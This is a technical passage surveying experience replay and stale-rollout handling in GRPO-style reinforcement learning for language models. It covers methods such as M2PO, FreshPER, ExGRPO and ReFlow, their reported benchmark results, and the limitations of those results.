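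Suppose generating a batch of rollouts takes 80 units of compute and updating the model on it takes 20. An update on new rollouts then takes 100 units, but a second update on the same rollouts takes only 20. The second update is worthwhile if it improves the model more than a fifth as much as an update on new rollouts would.

Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026) analysed this trade-off in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*. Old rollouts add variance and reusing them reduces the variety of the data, but the computing saved by generating fewer new ones may outweigh these drawbacks. They show that using only new rollouts is not the best choice when generation takes a lot of computing. In their experiments, a well-designed buffer greatly reduced the computing used for generation without lowering the model's final performance, and sometimes raised it. Tian and colleagues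 note that these tests were limited in scale and scope.

### What differs from a robot's buffer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has no critic. It generates a group of answers to one prompt, often eight, and gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, and many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. The learner makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

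Without a critic, there is no bootstrapping, so a false record can't corrupt the targets of other records through a value estimate. Next states rarely go stale, because the next state is the text so far plus the next token, though search results and other tool outputs are an exception. The grader can still assign wrong rewards, and the policy still changes after the rollouts are generated.

GRPO computes an importance ratio for each token and clips it. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token in a correct answer stops contributing to the update once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when the model generated it, and a token in a wrong answer stops contributing once it is less than 0.8 times as likely.

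Ma and colleagues argue that language models drift unusually fast, since one update to billions of parameters can shift the output substantially. Individual tokens seem to change less. When *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* allowed rollouts to be up to 60 training steps old, the learner clipped fewer than 1 per cent of the replayed tokens. But small changes multiply over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.998 times as likely as before, the whole answer becomes only 0.14 times as likely. Probability ratios for single tokens leave out most of this change, because they ignore changes in the mix of states (here, the text before each token).

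Replay with a critic is rare for language models. The survey describes it as unexplored, though there is at least one earlier example, *ArCHer* (2024), which trained language-model agents with a critic and a replay buffer. *ArCHer* tested several buffer sizes on a city-guessing game. Learning was unstable when the buffer held only the newest 48 rollouts, probably because the learner overfitted them. Larger buffers were more stable, but beyond a certain size, enlarging the buffer further made no meaningful difference.

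### Lag without reuse

A rollout can be old even if the learner uses it only once. In asynchronous training, some machines generate answers while others update the model, so a rollout is already several updates old when the learner receives it, a delay called lag. Asynchronous training saves waiting time, which Tian and colleagues found could take up to 60 per cent of a training iteration. Replay reduces the number of new rollouts needed, but the model can overfit the ones it sees repeatedly.

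Lag also builds up in queues. If 1,024 finished rollouts are waiting and the learner uses 256 per update, a new one waits four updates. Some systems, including ReFlow, load new weights partway through generating an answer, so its beginning and end come from different versions of the model. An importance ratio for such a rollout is correct only if the system stored each token's probability when it generated the token.

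Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, tested how much lag training can tolerate. They put each new rollout in a queue and used it once, a fixed number of updates later. GRPO's accuracy fell steadily as they raised the delay from 0 to 256 updates. Even a delay of 0 involved some lag, because the learner made four updates on each round of rollouts.

They then removed the clipping. With a delay of 256 updates, the model at first did much better than with clipping, and sometimes as well as with new rollouts, but training eventually collapsed. The old rollouts therefore still contained useful information, and clipping had discarded part of it. On a model with 32 billion parameters, GRPO clipped 1.22 per cent of tokens at a delay of 256 and 0.05 per cent at a delay of 0. The clipped tokens were often ones where the model was unsure how to continue, such as "First", "Thus"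 and "verify", which begin or connect steps of reasoning.

Their method, M2PO, discards only the most extreme tokens. It considers the tokens that ordinary clipping could affect, computes (log r)² for each, where r is the importance ratio, and removes the tokens with the largest values until the average is at most 0.04. Suppose 98 tokens in correct answers have a ratio of 1.1, one has 1.5 and one has 20. The average is 0.10, and removing the token with a ratio of 20 lowers it to 0.01. M2PO therefore keeps the token with a ratio of 1.5, which ordinary clipping would have excluded.

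The table shows average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, no added delay | GRPO, 256 updates | M2PO, 256 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

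M2PO on old rollouts matched GRPO on new ones, but the table has no results for M2PO on new rollouts, so the delay may still have hurt performance. Zheng, Zhao and Chen suspect that ordinary clipping does some harm even with no delay. They also report each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its average score on the same benchmarks, which hides any later decline. Four other methods designed for moderate lag mostly broke down early at a delay of 256 updates.

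Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *BAPO* that, with stale data, the model's answers also quickly become less varied and answers with negative advantages dominate the updates. Arnal and colleagues found that their replay buffer preserved variety, so the loss of variety is not inevitable.

### How a stored baseline goes out of date

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline for each answer's advantage, so stored advantages become outdated as the model improves. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and the model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time. A correct answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.2. Once the model solves the problem 80 per cent of the time, these advantages should be 0.2 and −0.8. A learner that replays the stored values overstates the advantage of correct answers fourfold and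 understates the size of the penalty for wrong answers by the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this, because the standard deviation is 0.4 at both success rates.

In theory, an outdated baseline adds noise but not bias if the learner replays correct and wrong answers alike and uses full importance ratios. The error adds the same amount to every answer's advantage, and the effects cancel on average because the model cannot make every answer more likely at once. Clipping and selective replay disrupt this cancellation. If the learner mostly replays old successes with an advantage of 0.8, it pushes the model towards the wording of those answers at the expense of other correct ones.

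Measuring the current success rate requires the model to answer the prompt again, which uses the computing time that replay was supposed to save. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* uses the outdated rate but limits its age. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead groups one old correct answer with seven new answers to the same prompt and computes the advantages from the mixed group. If five of the new answers are correct, the mean reward is 6/8 and the old answer's advantage is 0.25. If none are, the mean is 1/8 and its advantage is 0.875. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from a group in which every answer failed.

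This keeps the baseline current but reduces the number of rollouts the model generates by only about 6 per cent. Half the prompts in each ExGRPO batch come from the buffer, and each of those needs seven new answers instead of eight.

A grading error also affects the baseline. Suppose the grader marked two of eight answers correct, but a corrected grader marks those two and two more correct. The group's mean reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the advantages of all eight answers change. The two answers originally marked correct, for example, go from an advantage of 0.75 to 0.5. The operator should therefore store the whole group's answers, even if the learner draws them one at a time. Running the new grader on stored text usually takes far less computation than generating new answers.

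### Letting priorities decay

Ma and colleagues tried prioritised replay with a penalty for age. Their method, FreshPER, gives each rollout the priority

(|reward| + ε) × exp(−age/τ)

where ε is a constant that keeps the priority above zero, age counts updates, and τ is usually 500. The priority halves about every 347 updates. In each round the learner makes one update on new rollouts and two on replayed ones.

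The argument for exponential decay uses the effective sample size. If the current and old policies have a KL divergence of D, then n old rollouts are worth at most n × exp(−D) new ones. At a divergence of 1, an old rollout is worth at most 37 per cent of a new one. Ma and colleagues get exponential decay by assuming that the divergence grows in proportion to age, a step they describe as a heuristic. This assumption fits a policy that wanders at random. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the divergence at first grows roughly with the square of age, so rollouts keep their value for longer than under exponential decay and then lose it faster. Old rollouts may also be worth much less than the formula suggests, because it gives only an upper bound.

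The table shows each method's highest score. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, with scores from −1 to 3. The other figures are success rates.

| Task | No replay | Ordinary prioritised replay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
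| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice), text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

FreshPER makes three updates per round, compared with one for the learner without replay. Extra updates alone don't explain its lead, since ordinary prioritised replay makes as many and did worst on every task. But that comparison is also confounded. According to the listed settings, ordinary prioritised replay used weights to correct for its uneven sampling, and FreshPER by default did not. The priorities in ordinary prioritised replay also never fell, because they were based on stored rewards, which don't change as TD errors do.

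On simple Sokoban, the peak score fell as decay slowed, from 2.30 with τ = 500 to 1.50 with τ = 1000 and −0.90 with τ = 1500. The drop is surprisingly large. A run had at most 400 rounds, or 1,200 updates. FreshPER raises priorities to the power 0.6, so by the end of the longest runs the learner would draw the oldest rollout 24 per cent as often as a new one with the same reward at τ = 500, and 62 per cent as often at τ = 1500. All the runs used a single random seed, so part of the difference may be chance.

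On the text version of FrozenLake, the ranking was different. Peak scores were 0.266 with τ = 500, 0.336 with τ = 1000 and 0.328 with τ = 1500. So the best τ depends on the task, and the small gains in the main table are within the range of this variation. Peak scores also don't show the late declines that occurred in several runs. On FrozenLake, adding weights to offset the uneven draws barely raised the peak but kept the score at that level until the end.

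Replay gave little or no benefit on two easier tasks. On a simple grid, every method found the best route, and both kinds of replay made learning temporarily unstable. On grade-school mathematics, the model already solved more than 93 per cent of the problems, and all methods levelled off at about 97 per cent.

Ma and colleagues also had to change other settings for the smaller models. Training with replay often diverged until they limited advantages to 0.2 instead of 20, and it worked better without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. They used the same settings to train the smaller models without replay, which may have put those runs at a disadvantage.

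### An age limit with new rollouts in every batch

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* deletes rollouts after ten training steps. Each batch contains all the new rollouts from groups with mixed results, plus half as many old ones. The learner draws old rollouts more often if they had large advantages, and these are mostly rare successes on hard prompts and rare failures on easy ones. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the learner draws it about 2.6 times as often as each of the others.

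The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks over three seeds. Naive replay uses the same age limit and batch size but draws whole groups at random from a single pool of new and old rollouts.

| Model size (parameters) | No replay | Naive replay | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.2 | 11.3 | 11.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| 4 billion | 27.8 | 26.9 | 29.4 |

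The gains were small, and at 4 billion parameters the full method's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 8 or 16 tries rose more clearly, from 42.0 to 48.9 per cent. A single run with 8 billion parameters showed no gain.

Tests of the separate parts used one seed each. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 15.8 without replay, 16.5 with an age limit of one step, 16.6 with a limit of ten steps, and 15.3 with a limit of 60. Most of the average gain therefore did not need older rollouts, although they did help the model solve more problems at least once. Keeping the new rollouts in every batch mattered most for the largest model. It scored 23.5 when the learner drew the whole batch from a mixed pool, about three points below its score without replay.

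This method generates as many rollouts per step as ordinary GRPO but trains on more. After training on the same number of tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model with replay scored 0.75 points higher on average than the one without, using 86 per cent as many prompts.

Priorities based on advantage, like those based on TD error, could favour false records. If the grader wrongly accepts one answer in a group that otherwise failed, that answer gets the largest advantage in the group in absolute value. So does a correct answer that the grader rejects when all the others passed. These experiments used an automatic checker for mathematics, where such errors should be rare. They are probably more common with incomplete software tests or a learned grader.

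### Replay to keep the learner busy

ReFlow uses replay to reduce the number of new rollouts it needs. When too few have arrived to fill a batch, the learner adds rollouts it has already used. Tian and colleagues first tried reusing a fixed share of the previous step's rollouts, which slowed learning and lowered the final performance of a 4-billion-parameter model. They then capped replayed rollouts at half of a batch, halved the weight of their loss, and required them to come from the current version of the model or the one before it. At that cap, replayed rollouts have a third of the influence on an update, since 0.5 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3.

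A simple formula shows why a small amount of replay can help. Let a be the replayed rollouts' share of influence, v and u the variances of the gradients from new and replayed rollouts, and b the bias of the replayed gradient. If their random errors are uncorrelated and the new gradient is unbiased, the expected squared error is at most

(1 − a)²v + a²(u + b²)

With v = u = b = 1, the error is 1 without replay and 0.67 at the best share, a = 1/3. With b = 3, a share of 1/3 raises the error to 1.56, and the best share is only 1/11. The best share is never zero, but finding it requires knowing the bias, which nobody knows in practice. The formula also covers only one update, so it leaves out the overfitting that repeated use can cause.

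With the limits in place, ReFlow processed 1.19 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as other systems on mathematics, and 1.07 to 1.92 times as many on coding tasks with several rounds of interaction. These figures overstate the benefit because they count replayed tokens as well as new ones. ReFlow also moves processors between generation and training as needed, and no test separated the effect of this from that of replay.

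The better evidence is that ReFlow reached rewards similar to the other systems' in substantially less time, both on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model and on coding with a 4-billion-parameter one. Tian and colleagues measured these rewards during training, not on separate test problems. With the 8-billion-parameter model, ReFlow's learner was idle 16 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for an asynchronous system without replay.

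Parthasarathy's *How Much Stale Rollout Reuse Can Verifier-Based RLOO Tolerate?*, a student project on arithmetic puzzles, found that the amount of replay, the age of the rollouts and the clipping limit interact, and that heavier replay requires tighter clipping. M2PO benefited from looser clipping, but it used each rollout only once.

### Replaying successes, including lucky ones

Some methods replay only correct answers. *RLEP* (2025) first trains a model in the ordinary way, uses it to generate correct answers, and adds some of these to the groups of new answers in a second training run. The replayed answers therefore come from a model that has already finished training, while the current model is still being trained.

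ExGRPO replays the model's own correct answers from earlier in the same run. It stops replaying a prompt once all the model's answers to it are correct, and it slightly favours prompts with a success rate near 50 per cent. For each prompt, it picks the stored answer with the lowest entropy, meaning the one where the current model is least uncertain about each next token. Replay starts only when the model answers more than 35 per cent of a batch correctly.

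Across five models, ExGRPO raised average scores by 3.5 points on mathematics and 7.6 points on other reasoning tests, compared with training only on new rollouts. Some of the smaller differences between versions of the method are probably due to chance. For example, the standard preference for medium difficulty gives a prompt the model solves one time in eight 93 per cent as much weight as one it solves half the time. Widening the preference raises this only to 97 per cent, yet the average mathematics score fell from 48.4 to 46.2. The model did worse than without replay when three quarters of each batch's prompts came from the buffer.

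A model can reach a correct final answer through unsound reasoning, and a grader that checks only the answer will still mark it correct. Suppose the model reasons soundly on 5 per cent of its attempts at a hard problem, always gets those right, and guesses correctly on 10 per cent of the rest. Of every 1,000 attempts, 50 are sound successes and 95 are lucky ones, so about two thirds of the stored successes are unsound. If the model later reasons soundly 80 per cent of the time, only about 2 per cent of its new successes are lucky. Successes from early in training are therefore the least trustworthy, and they stay in the buffer if it has no age limit.

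Zhan and colleagues had a larger language model judge the reasoning in correct answers. Sound reasoning tended to have lower entropy, so they select for low entropy. They also describe a "snowball effect", in which replaying correct answers reached by unsound reasoning teaches the model to repeat the same mistake. In one case, models began to put invalid blocks of code in their answers to mathematics problems, which Zhan and colleagues traced to high-entropy answers in the buffer.

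This is evidence that lucky successes can do harm, but it doesn't show how much they lower scores. Choosing answers by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, and random choice was slightly better than no replay. Lucky successes may help a weak model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved so few problems that ordinary training collapsed, and Zhan and colleagues attribute its recovery to replaying the "lucky hits" it had found early. Low entropy is an imperfect test, since a model can be confidently wrong. An operator could check a random sample of stored successes by hand, starting with the oldest answers to the hardest prompts.
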